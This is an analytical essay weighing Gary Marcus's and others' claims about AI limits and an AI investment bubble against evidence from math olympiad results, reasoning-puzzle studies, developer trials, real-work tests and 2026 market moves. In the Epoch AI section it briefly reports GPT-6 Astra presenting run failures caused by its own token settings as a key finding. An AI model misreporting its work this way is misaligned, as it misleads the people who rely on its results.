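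OpenAI's result separates the two definitions well. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Deni Ellis Béchard reports that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students did, without internet access or mathematical software. Three former medalists graded its proofs. The OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck, whom Willison quotes, called the model "a next-word prediction machine" that had "no tools no nothing." Its developers credited reinforcement learning and much longer thinking time. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team used general methods for hard-to-check tasks instead of formal verification tools. So the training may not have relied much on the kind of rule-based examiner Marcus had pointed to in R1.

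DeepMind's change of method also counts against the narrow claim. Its 2024 hybrid, the best-known neurosymbolic mathematics system, needed people to translate the problems, took up to three days on some of them and scored 28, one point short of gold that year. In 2025, as Willison describes, DeepMind instead used a single model that read the problems as written and finished in the allotted time. The 2025 result was better, though the scores are not strictly comparable because the two contests had different problems.

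Marcus did not count these medals as support for his own position. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Davis and Marcus (2025) called the results "awfully impressive" and complained that neither company had explained its methods. They suggested that OpenAI's system was "not simply a standard LLM," mainly because its proofs read like a nervous speaker's notes. An odd style is a sign of unusual training, which OpenAI confirmed, but it is little evidence either way on whether the system contained a symbolic engine.

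They also noticed that on a difficult geometry problem, DeepMind's model wrote a traditional proof, while OpenAI's turned the figure into equations and then worked through more than 300 lines of algebra. This was symbol manipulation on a large scale, and a neural network did it by writing one line after another. Marcus could reply that the network must therefore have learned to handle symbols. If so, it learned this in training, without the separate machinery he had said developers would need to add.

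The medals are hard to reconcile with Marcus's claim in July 2024 that language models "literally can't sanity-check their own work" and do not reason through problems at all. A year later, a language model without tools produced five complete proofs and left the sixth problem unanswered. Alex Wei, one of its developers, considered this ability to recognize failure an early sign of progress. We can't infer much about hallucination in general from one unanswered problem, but the five correct proofs are good evidence that the model could catch or avoid mistakes over many pages.

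Two findings limit what can be concluded from the gold medals. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, so the medals were weak evidence of a sudden leap. Davis and Marcus added a late note about two researchers, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, who got an existing Google model to solve the same five problems, with hints on two, by taking it through a fixed series of steps. The same model had averaged only 13 points in an independent test, so a program around a network can apparently help a great deal, even in a contest that a network can also win alone.

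### OpenAI's results of October 2026

Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, forecast that AI would produce "world-class mathematicians" within a year. Davis and Marcus called this "pure fantasy," noting that an AI system had autonomously proved a theorem of even middling importance only once, in 1996. In May 2026, within the year Schmidt had forecast, an OpenAI reasoning model found a counterexample to a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. It is debatable whether this result made the model a world-class mathematician, but it showed that Schmidt's forecast was not a fantasy.

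Marcus's own post about the counterexample, *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, contains an argument against the neurosymbolic explanation. In it, he printed an email from Newport, who thought the real technical news was that the system had reasoned at length in text, without the intricate programs that earlier systems had put around language models to explore mathematical possibilities. Newport still expected smaller models with more powerful programs around them to dominate in the future.

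Five months later, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. Almost all of them came from a single AI agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI put the average compute at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. So far, that is the opposite of the trend Newport expected.

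Proof checking played a smaller part in the October results than in the Riemann proof, which Claude and Alpöge delivered entirely in Lean. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found complete Lean certificates for 42% of them, so more than 200 lacked one when OpenAI published them. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which announced an earlier batch, OpenAI explained that the model had found the arguments first and translated them into Lean afterward, so Lean certified those successes without having caused them.

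The October results are a less clean test than the Olympiad, because OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether the model could run programs during its search. It published the prompts for only ten results. The most striking result, a partial advance toward the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more computation.

Marcus can still make a good case for the checker. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372 of them, or 9%. By October 10, three of the proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs. People who want to rely on hundreds of new proofs need some way to find the bad ones, and a symbolic program does this better than another language model. But even a Lean certificate may not match the written proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*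 (Torres, 2026) summarizes a paper showing that the checker had approved a different argument from the written one in an OpenAI result on fluid motion.

### What would count against the claim

Marcus did name one result in advance, a bigger GPT-3 that could follow whole novels and films, but that tests pure scaling, not whether the missing ingredient is symbols, because a model could also improve through reinforcement learning or longer thinking. In his posts on AlphaGeometry, R1, o3 and Claude Code, he does not name any result that would count against the need for symbols.

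Marcus often treats the limits of pure scaling and the need for symbolic tools as a single claim. In a 2026 post on X about his 2022 essay, he wrote that time had shown him "quite right about all of that," meaning both. Reasoning models do support his view that AI needs something besides bigger pretraining runs, but they support his case for symbols only if reinforcement learning and long chains of thought count as symbolic. He suggests that they partly do, because reasoning models search through several solutions and combine them. But search is also one of the two methods, along with learning, that Richard Sutton recommended in *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay often cited in favor of scaling, so Sutton can claim the same models as evidence. Sutton told Nature that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element to today's systems "is probably a mistake."

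The claim about AGI is also hard to refute for a practical reason. No company will withhold a code interpreter from its best model just to settle a debate, so on the broad definition the first AGI will almost certainly be neurosymbolic, whether or not it needed to be. To learn whether a model needs such tools, researchers have to test it without them.

The odds calculation used earlier for a plateau shows how much this matters. Suppose someone believes, as Marcus did in 2022, that there is an 80% chance AI will have to include symbols, or odds of 4 to 1. A model then does better with Python than without it. The chance of that result might be 95% if symbols are necessary and 90% if they are merely useful, so the belief rises only to 81%. Suppose instead that a model wins Olympiad gold without tools, and that this was four times as likely if symbols are unnecessary. The belief then falls from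 80% to 50%. These numbers are illustrative, and someone who thinks that AGI needs symbols but high school mathematics does not could reasonably lower their estimate much less. But no plausible choice of numbers would make better scores with tools strong evidence that AI needs symbols.

Marcus's best reply is that he never promised more than a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic AI. When someone asked on X why he treats the laboratories' use of symbolic tools as a failure, he answered "I don't!" In 2025 he cautioned that "bolting" interpreters onto language models might not lead to AGI, and that the companies disclose too little for outsiders to know what their models contain. DeepMind, for instance, said it had trained its Olympiad model partly on theorem-proving data, some of which symbolic programs may have generated. Many of his colleagues share his general expectation. In a 2025 survey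 of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the vast majority doubted that neural networks alone would reach human-level intelligence, and most thought symbolic AI would have to play a large part.

Researchers who credit the network can answer that Python interpreters existed for decades before they were any use to a language model. The network has to recognize when a program would help, write it, and make sense of the output. GPT-2 could not have done much with an interpreter. On this view, tool use is one more skill that training improves, and better results with tools partly reflect a better network. Marcus partly concedes this when he writes that the system producing the code still depends heavily on its training examples and that the code is often faulty on unfamiliar problems. In complaining about those faults, he assumes that the quality of a program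 depends on the network that wrote it, which must also be true when the program works.

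## Selecting failures as evidence

The faults that Marcus and other critics publish are usually real, and readers can often reproduce them. But a collection of them can mislead, because it leaves out how often the same system succeeds.

### Counting only the failures

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks and fails 400 of them. People trust its successor more and give it 10,000 tasks, of which it fails 500. The failure rate has fallen from 40% to 5% and the number of successes has risen from 600 to 9,500, but a critic who collects failures now has 100 more to publish.

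The number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of attempts, so it grows whenever use grows faster than the rate falls. People also bring harder tasks to a better model, which can keep the failure rate steady while the model improves.

The odds calculation used earlier for a plateau shows how little we learn from chosen failures. Anyone who searches 10,000 attempts is practically certain to find ten bad ones, whether the model fails 5% of the time or 40%, so finding them should not change anyone's odds on which rate is correct. A small random sample is much more informative. If someone picks 20 tasks at random and the model fails one, that result is about 770 times as likely at a 5% failure rate as at 40%.

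Companies also select their evidence, by showing successes at product launches without counting the failed attempts. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 were easier to judge because readers could compare them with the number of problems the model attempted.

### What a failure can refute

One confirmed failure refutes a claim that a system never fails. In a comment on Marcus's *ChatGPT in Shambles*, a reader quotes a Stanford study of legal research tools advertised as free of hallucinations. Two of the tools gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time, and a third more than 34% of the time. A lawyer has good reason to care about those figures, however fast the technology is improving. The study refuted the advertising, but it also showed an improvement, since the tools made fewer errors than GPT-4.

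Testing a claim that progress has stopped requires comparing older and newer models on the same tasks, or on tasks of similar difficulty. A ridiculous mistake by today's model shows that the model is imperfect, but its predecessor may have made the same mistake ten times as often.

| Claim | What a few chosen failures can do | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system never makes this mistake | Refute it | One confirmed case is enough |
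| The system is reliable enough for a certain job | Raise a doubt | An error rate on typical tasks from that job |
| The best system matches experts at everything | Refute it, if the best system failed and experts succeed | The same tasks given to experts |
| AI has stopped improving | Very little | Older and newer models compared on the same tasks |

### Marcus's table of states

In early 2025 the investor Masayoshi Son said that AGI would arrive even sooner than the two to three years he had recently predicted. Marcus responded by testing ChatGPT in a conversation of about ten minutes. He asked it for a table of US states and then for the number of vowels in the names of Canadian provinces. He told readers he was using the "unpaid" version.

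That version ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024 without the reasoning training that had produced most of the recent progress. A LessWrong poster then tried the tasks on o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI offered to subscribers for $20 a month.

| Task | Free version, tested by Marcus | o1, in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| List every state with its population and income | Left out more than half; a longer list omitted Alaska | Listed all 50 |
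| Add population density | Added it to the incomplete table | Seemed to work |
| Count the vowels in place names | Counted nine in "British Columbia," which has six, and treated "h" as a vowel | Worked on US states; not tried on Canadian provinces |

The retest was informal. Its author lost patience before reaching the Canadian provinces and expected that the tables still contained some mistakes. It also covered only tasks that the weaker model had failed, the same flaw Davis had found in Alexander's retest of the GPT-3 questions. But it showed that a model already on sale could avoid the particular errors Marcus had published.

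Marcus's test was a fair warning to people who used the free version, but it was poor evidence for his broader conclusion that, despite "constant claims of exponential progress," ChatGPT was "pretty much the same mix of brilliance and stupidity" as two years before. To judge how far the technology had come, he needed to test the best model available. A stronger example in the same post came from Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, who had asked OpenAI's new Operator agent to file expense reports. It found the right websites but then went wrong. The LessWrong author agreed with Marcus that agents were not yet working well.

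The LessWrong author later reported talking with Marcus on Twitter, where the two "smoothed things over a bit," and wondered whether the post had been a good idea. One participant had found Marcus willing to admit mistakes, but another had approached him three or four times in good faith and found his replies frustrating.

Marcus has also run similar tests by hand. In *ChatGPT Blows Mapmaking 101*, he asked for a map of states with major ports and above-average incomes, and ChatGPT highlighted Illinois, which was not in its own data table. He granted that ChatGPT was "very good at some things." But each post reports one conversation, so readers cannot tell how many others went well.

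In February 2025, Marcus also supported his 2022 essay by pointing to failures of Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. A paper on tariffs written with the tool contained invented numbers, and the tool mixed up which athletes had played for which teams and when. These examples supported his claim that hallucinations and reasoning errors would persist, but without an error rate they could not show whether such errors were becoming rarer. He conceded that the essay "didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work," a kind of success that a list of failures omits.

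### Apple's "Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a more systematic study of failure, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty the researchers could raise one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle from the Tufts robot experiment that forbids putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved swapping checkers, rearranging blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left together.

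Apple's team chose puzzles because models may have seen standard math test questions during training, and because a simulator could check every move. They analyzed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. They also compared models that reason at length with near-identical versions that do not.

On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, with less computation. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, though they were well under their length limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

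The failures were uneven. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but it went wrong after about four moves of a river puzzle that takes only 11. The researchers suspected that the models had seen fewer examples of the river puzzle in training. They concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning," though they acknowledged that their puzzles covered only "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks."

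Marcus wrote about the study within days, in a newsletter post titled "A knockout blow for LLMs?" He treated the study as bad news for anyone hoping that reasoning training would make up for the limits of pure scaling, and argued that LLMs were not a direct route to AGI. But he conceded that many people fail the eight-disk tower and that deep learning was not dead. As with his 2022 essay, the title was bolder than the text.

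Alex Lawsen published a rebuttal the same month, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen made three main objections. The first was that a long list of moves can exceed the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may produce. Some models had written that they were stopping "to avoid making this too long."

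The token limit cannot explain most of the result. The eight-disk tower takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of ten per move, and the main models could use 64,000. Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed well before reaching the limit and suggested that they had chosen to stop early. Early stopping may explain some of the unfinished answers, but the Apple team also found wrong moves partway through.

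The second objection was stronger. Apple's team had included unsolvable river puzzles, with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, and had scored the models as failing them. This invalidates the results for those sizes, but not the failure on the solvable 11-move version.

For the third objection, Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that solves a 15-disk tower, and they nearly always succeeded. He admitted that he had run too few trials for a firm result. The Tower of Hanoi is also a standard programming exercise, so the models had probably seen many such programs. The models could produce the right procedure in his test but could not reliably carry it out step by step themselves in Apple's.

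Lawsen also made a statistical point about the word "collapse." If a model has the same small chance of a mistake on every move, its chance of finishing without one drops steeply as the puzzle gets longer.

| Disks | Moves needed | Flawless runs at 99% accuracy per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
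| 12 | 4,095 | Almost none | 2% | 66% |

A sudden drop to zero can therefore happen without any sudden loss of ability. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model that made a tenth as many mistakes per move would still collapse, but about three disks later. A critic could report a collapse for both models and miss the tenfold improvement. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which doesn't fit all of Apple's results. Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before the 50th with twelve.

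Later work supported parts of both arguments. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the tower in stages, but the models still failed at around eight disks, so the length of the answer did not fully explain the failures. When the team used only solvable river puzzles, the models solved versions with more than 100 pairs. That November, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues completed a 20-disk tower, which takes over a million moves, without an error. They split the work into single moves and had language models vote on each one.

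The Apple study was good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure unaided, but weak evidence of a lasting barrier, since Meyerson's team overcame the same difficulty within months. Marcus could count their method as a hybrid, because an ordinary program organized the models' work, but this would not support a claim that AI systems had stopped improving.

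### METR's trial of software developers

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in early 2025 that avoided hand-picked examples (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). It recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 real tasks from projects they already worked on, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%.

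The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted a cut of almost 40%. The trial was therefore good evidence against assuming that AI speeds up all programming, and against relying on users' impressions of how much it helps.

Becker and colleagues warned readers not to generalize too far. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, so an assistant was less useful than it would be on a small or unfamiliar project. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and the researchers wrote that the result did not rule out later models helping even these developers.

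METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new developers 4% less. The plausible ranges ran from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so a slowdown remained possible for both groups.

METR called these figures "only very weak evidence" of how much AI helped, because the trial was probably missing many of AI's successes. Some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

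Suppose ten tasks would take equally long by hand, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the other seven. AI then saves 15% of the total time, but if the developer withholds the three tasks where it helps, the trial will show no saving. METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but could not tell by how much.

Many people heard about the slowdown and missed the revision. In Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, a blogger recalls that the first result was "all over the place" and describes finding the February update only later. Others misread the revision, which changed the estimate for the original developers from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected posts that presented the 18% speedup as proven. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a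 research review from August, made the opposite mistake by calling the estimate "essentially unchanged."

A critic can still fairly cite the 2025 trial to show that impressions of productivity are unreliable. Anyone who cites it as evidence about the tools of late 2026 should mention that METR itself thought developers were probably working faster with AI by the start of 2026.

### Epoch AI's test on real work

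Current models still fail at a good deal of ordinary professional work. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) concluded in *The Epoch Brief* that AI could "not yet" do their jobs.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged AI models by the standards they apply to employees. The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a cluttered chart, where a human designer made a simple one.

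None of the newer models in Epoch AI's November round met the employee standard on any task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. But two Claude models matched a contractor's standard at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

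These failures refute any claim that the best models can already replace Epoch's staff. They also support the critics' complaint that benchmark scores exaggerate how useful a model is at work. But they do not show a plateau. The best average rose by 17 points between two rounds published less than a month apart, though this comparison assumes the tasks and grading stayed the same. A reader who heard only that no model had passed would have missed the improvement.

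The choice of tasks can also hide progress. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. They disclosed the change, and their reason was sensible. But if evaluators drop every task that a model masters, the remaining tasks will always be ones it fails.

Epoch AI's earlier article *How close is AI to taking my job* suggested choosing real tasks and checking regularly how much better AI gets at them. The Remote Labor Index does something similar with 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video production. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system succeeded on 2.5% of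 projects when the index began and on 15.8% in a later test. Successes therefore rose about sixfold, from about six projects to 38, while failures fell only from 234 to 202.

The kinds of failure may be changing too. The business professor Ethan Mollick tried Fable 5.2 before its launch in November 2026. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) reports that it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that the gaps were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations." This is one experienced user's judgment rather than a measured error rate. If he is right, critics will find fewer mistakes as easy to show as a missing Alaska, and readers will need more expertise to recognize the rest.

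## From limits on capability to a financial bubble

By the autumn of 2026, Marcus was writing more about money than about language models' mistakes. At least seven of twelve posts that Marcus (2026) published between October 14 and November 10 concerned AI companies, the stock market or the return on AI spending, and none of the twelve titles mentioned scaling or a wall. He had good reason to cover technology shares, which were falling fast at the time, but share prices are weak evidence of whether models are still improving.

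### Why a company can fail while its technology improves

A financial bubble forms when investors pay more for companies than their future profits can justify. Those profits depend on prices and costs as well as on the quality of the product. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) puts the reported cost of developing Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family at $10 billion. If a rival offered something nearly as good six months later at a tenth of the price, customers would gain from both, but a laboratory that had spent that much might never recover it.

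Marcus has argued since 2023 that the laboratories have no technical "moat," or advantage that rivals cannot copy, because they all use similar methods and data. A wall would make it easier for rivals to catch up with the leader, which could lead to a price war. But rapid progress by every laboratory could also cause a price war, so low profits could occur with or without a wall. A wall might even raise profits for a while, because laboratories could stop paying to train bigger models if they knew those models would be no better.

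The two subjects do meet at reliability, because error-prone models attract fewer paying customers.

People who believe in the technology can also believe there is a bubble. In August 2025 Altman told reporters that in bubbles "smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth." Lichtenberg (2025) grouped that remark with the botched release of GPT-5 and a discouraging MIT survey of corporate AI projects in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, under a headline that presented the backlash as validating Marcus. Of the three, only the GPT-5 release had much to do with whether models were still improving.

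Luu points out that even if OpenAI and Anthropic became worthless, current models would still change how people work, and the failures would mainly affect who got rich. On November 16, 2026, Marcus announced that the AI bubble seemed to have popped. On the same day, Alpöge and Claude finished their work on the Riemann hypothesis.

### Marcus's financial forecasts

Marcus made his first extended financial argument in August 2023, in *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?* He wrote that valuations assumed trillion-dollar markets, while revenue was rumored to be in the hundreds of millions. He expected programmers to keep paying because they could find and fix the errors, but thought other customers might soon become discouraged. He thought search might be the only use that could make enough money, but hallucinations were an obstacle. He warned that "the bubble could easily burst" if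 developers did not solve them.

In 2023, his business claim depended on his reliability claim. He thought OpenAI could struggle to justify its $29 billion valuation and that Microsoft and Nvidia shares might fall. He hedged heavily, gave no date, and wrote that it was hard to estimate how likely the consequences were.

His worst misjudgment in that essay was about programming. He wrote that coding and quick marketing copy together were not "remotely enough" to support the valuations of the time. Landymore (2026) reports in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* that business customers' spending on coding tools had become the industry's most promising source of income by 2026, though many of those customers were limiting their use because of the cost. Valuations had also grown. In May 2026, by Marcus's own account, people were talking about OpenAI going public at $1 trillion,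 more than 30 times the figure he had doubted.

He was more accurate about competition. In his next article, in 2023, he warned that OpenAI would lose its lead and that price wars would make profits hard to earn. Prices did fall, and in October 2026 he could cite a $20 billion cut to OpenAI's revenue forecast and competition from cheap Chinese models.

Around March 2025, in *GenAI's day of reckoning may have come*, Marcus wrote that the bubble's deflation "may have already started." He cited, among other reasons, an almost 18% fall in Nvidia's shares since the start of the year. The suggestion was premature. Nvidia reached record highs in the summer of 2026, and even after the autumn sell-off it was worth $3.6 trillion, roughly a third more than when he wrote.

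He did better that September, when he called the excitement over Oracle's deal to supply computing power to OpenAI "peak bubble." By November 16, 2026, Oracle's shares had lost about 61%. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index was higher in late 2026 than when he made the call, so a general market decline cannot explain the loss. This is probably his best financial forecast, since he named a company near its peak. But one company's shares are a small sample, and he chose to highlight Oracle after it had fallen.

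In October 2026, Marcus (2026) compared the leading laboratories to WeWork, the office-rental company whose plan to go public collapsed in 2019, in *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?* He wrote of the trillion-dollar offerings people had discussed in May, "Maybe that will still happen, but it probably shouldn't." He might be right about what the companies deserved, but his forecast allowed for either outcome.

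On November 10, Marcus (2026) explained in *Just say no to Anthropic's IPO* why he would not buy shares in the company's initial public offering. He wrote that revenue had grown 147% from the first quarter to the second but "a mere 47%" from the second to the third. The slowdown was sharp, and it mattered to anyone who had assumed the earlier pace would continue, but a company growing 47% every quarter would still multiply its revenue by 4.7 in a year.

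Three days later, in "The great Generative AI unraveling," Marcus wrote that he "didn't get *everything* right" and that inflated valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. He had never been able to say when investors would change their minds, because he thought that depended on psychology rather than economics. He now believed that "we may finally be near the end," but added that he could be wrong again.

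In the post, Marcus also separated his financial argument from his technical one. He acknowledged an argument that the systems were improving, but replied that "they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested." His financial argument could therefore hold without a wall, as long as progress lagged behind spending. In the same passage, though, he used financial evidence for a technical claim, writing that studies showing poor returns on AI seemed to bear out his warnings about reliability. Poor returns could also come from high prices, badly chosen projects or staff who had not learned to use the tools.

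Marcus's move from limits on capability to a financial bubble is a change of emphasis and doesn't meet the definition of a goalpost shift. He warned investors in 2018 and 2022 and made the moat argument in 2023, so he did not invent the business claim after the models improved. However, a crash in AI shares would not prove that deep learning had hit the wall he described in 2022.

### The market in November 2026

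The economist Kotlikoff (2026) reported in *The Market’s Tanking. Time to Rationally Panic?* that the Nasdaq fell 18% and the broader S&P 500 fell 12% between October 6 and November 20. He put investors' losses at close to $10 trillion. Marcus (2026) reported in *The markets dropped $2.5 trillion yesterday. What happens next?* that investors lost a quarter of that on November 5.

The Democrats had won the midterm elections, which made tighter regulation of AI more likely, and borrowing had become more expensive. Either could have pushed shares down even if investors had learned nothing new about the technology.

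Marcus focused on Huang's departure. Under Huang, Nvidia had invested in companies that bought its chips, including "neoclouds," which rent out computing power to AI developers. Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is, because the seller supplies some of the money customers spend on its chips. On November 16, Marcus wrote in *Game over, man?* (2026) that Nvidia was unlikely to keep financing the industry and that it "pretty much looks like game over for the current AI bubble." His reasoning was plausible, but it relied partly on an interim chief executive, Colette Kress, cutting back the deals. By December 1, Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) was describing Huang as chief executive again.

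Anthropic's offering provided an early test. Marcus had written on November 13 that the company would be lucky to get a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and on November 16 that selling shares in the middle of an apparent crash "won't be easy." He left open whether enough buyers would appear, and they did. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reports that the company sold more shares than planned, at $83 each instead of the planned $70 to $78. The sale raised about $81 billion, the most ever for an IPO.

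The price then swung widely.

| Date | Anthropic share price | Compared with the $83 offer |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, opening | $111.50 | 34% above |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | 17% above |
| November 25, low | $73.85 | 11% below |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | 28% above |
| December 3, close | $121.04 | 46% above |

ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives the first-day prices and puts the company's value at $2.01 trillion when trading opened and about $1.75 trillion at the close. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives the November 30 price. *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, gives the low and the December record, and attributes some of the volatility to the small number of shares available to trade. The 980 million shares on offer were only about 5% of the company, so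 a fairly small group of buyers and sellers set the price for all of it.

Each turn in the market seemed to favor a different side. On the first day of trading, Marcus published *It doesn’t look Anthropic’s IPO is going to save the tech industry*. The next day's trading supported him, as Anthropic fell another 12% and the Nasdaq lost the last of its gains for the year, according to Tangermann's *The Economy Is Low Key Crashing Right Now* (2026). On December 3, however, Anthropic was at a record and AI shares were recovering. On December 4, 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026) reported a 2.6% fall in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, with Nvidia leading the technology sell-off.

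Marcus was right that AI shares were vulnerable, and anyone who heeded his warning about Oracle would have avoided a large loss. But "game over" was too strong on November 16, when Anthropic was two days from pricing the largest share offering in history. Many others also used the word "bubble." Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission who is now at MIT, told CNN that week, "It's already a bubble." Gensler could reach that view by looking at spending, without any opinion about the limits of neural networks.

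### Luu's audit of Zitron

Zitron has made the business claim and the capability claim together since 2024, often using one to support the other. In 2026 Luu checked how Zitron's predictions had turned out. A list of the failed ones was already circulating on Reddit, but its author belonged to a forum for people who want AI to advance faster, and Luu wanted a less selective list.

Luu asked ChatGPT to collect predictions without favoring right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. When Luu thought ChatGPT had misread a post, the correction usually helped Zitron, because the prediction would have been wrong under ChatGPT's reading. Luu scored only predictions whose outcome was already known and removed any that were unfalsifiable or almost certain to come true. Luu also left out false statements about the present, such as Zitron's December 2024 claim that generative AI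 products had been "trapped in amber for over a year."

Luu concluded that the remaining predictions were generally wrong, as was the reasoning behind them. Google had forecast 500 million users for its Gemini assistant by the end of the year. Zitron called the number so unrealistic that someone should have been fired over it, but Gemini reached 750 million. Zitron also saw no realistic buyer for the coding company Cursor, which then sold for $60 billion. He expected hallucinations to stay at their 2024 level, which would have limited what AI could do.

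Luu examined in detail a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said Google and Microsoft were among the firms that no longer knew how to grow and were pushing AI into their products out of desperation. Luu compared these claims with the companies' accounts.

| Company | Revenue growth, 2025 | Revenue growth, first half of 2026 | Operating profit growth, 2025 | Operating profit growth, first half of 2026 |
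|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 15% | 23% | 15% | 30% |
| Microsoft | 17% | 18% | 21% | 19% |

Zitron's evidence about Meta was a fall in Facebook's monthly users, apparently taken from Similarweb, a company that estimates traffic to other companies' websites. Luu considers such figures too rough to show a decline, and Meta's own reports showed usage rising.

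The accounts refute the claim that these companies were dying or could no longer grow. They are weaker evidence on whether AI is a bubble, because most of the revenue came from established businesses such as advertising and office software, and a healthy company can still waste money on data centers. Meta's profit grew more slowly than its revenue in 2026. Landymore notes that Google lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October, after search advertising grew less than investors had expected. Having 750 million Gemini users also doesn't mean Google makes money from them.

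Luu also describes how the journalist Timothy B. Lee checked a spreadsheet in which Zitron estimated Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $3.6 billion. That total seemed to cast doubt on the company's own figures. Lee found that the spreadsheet omitted some dates, counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two months as one. The company's figures made sense once he corrected these errors.

Luu defended Zitron on one well-known prediction. The Reddit list counted Zitron wrong for saying that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the post and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money. OpenAI raised the money, which is consistent with what Zitron wrote.

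Luu nevertheless left this prediction unscored. OpenAI's own projections showed costs above revenue, so it was bound to need more money or fail, and predicting that took little insight. Counting such predictions can distort a forecaster's record under a common measure called the Brier score. It squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), then averages the results. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Ten forecasts made with 99% confidence that all prove wrong score a terrible 0.98. Adding 990 correct statements of the obvious, also at 99%, lowers the average to about 0.01, which looks nearly perfect.

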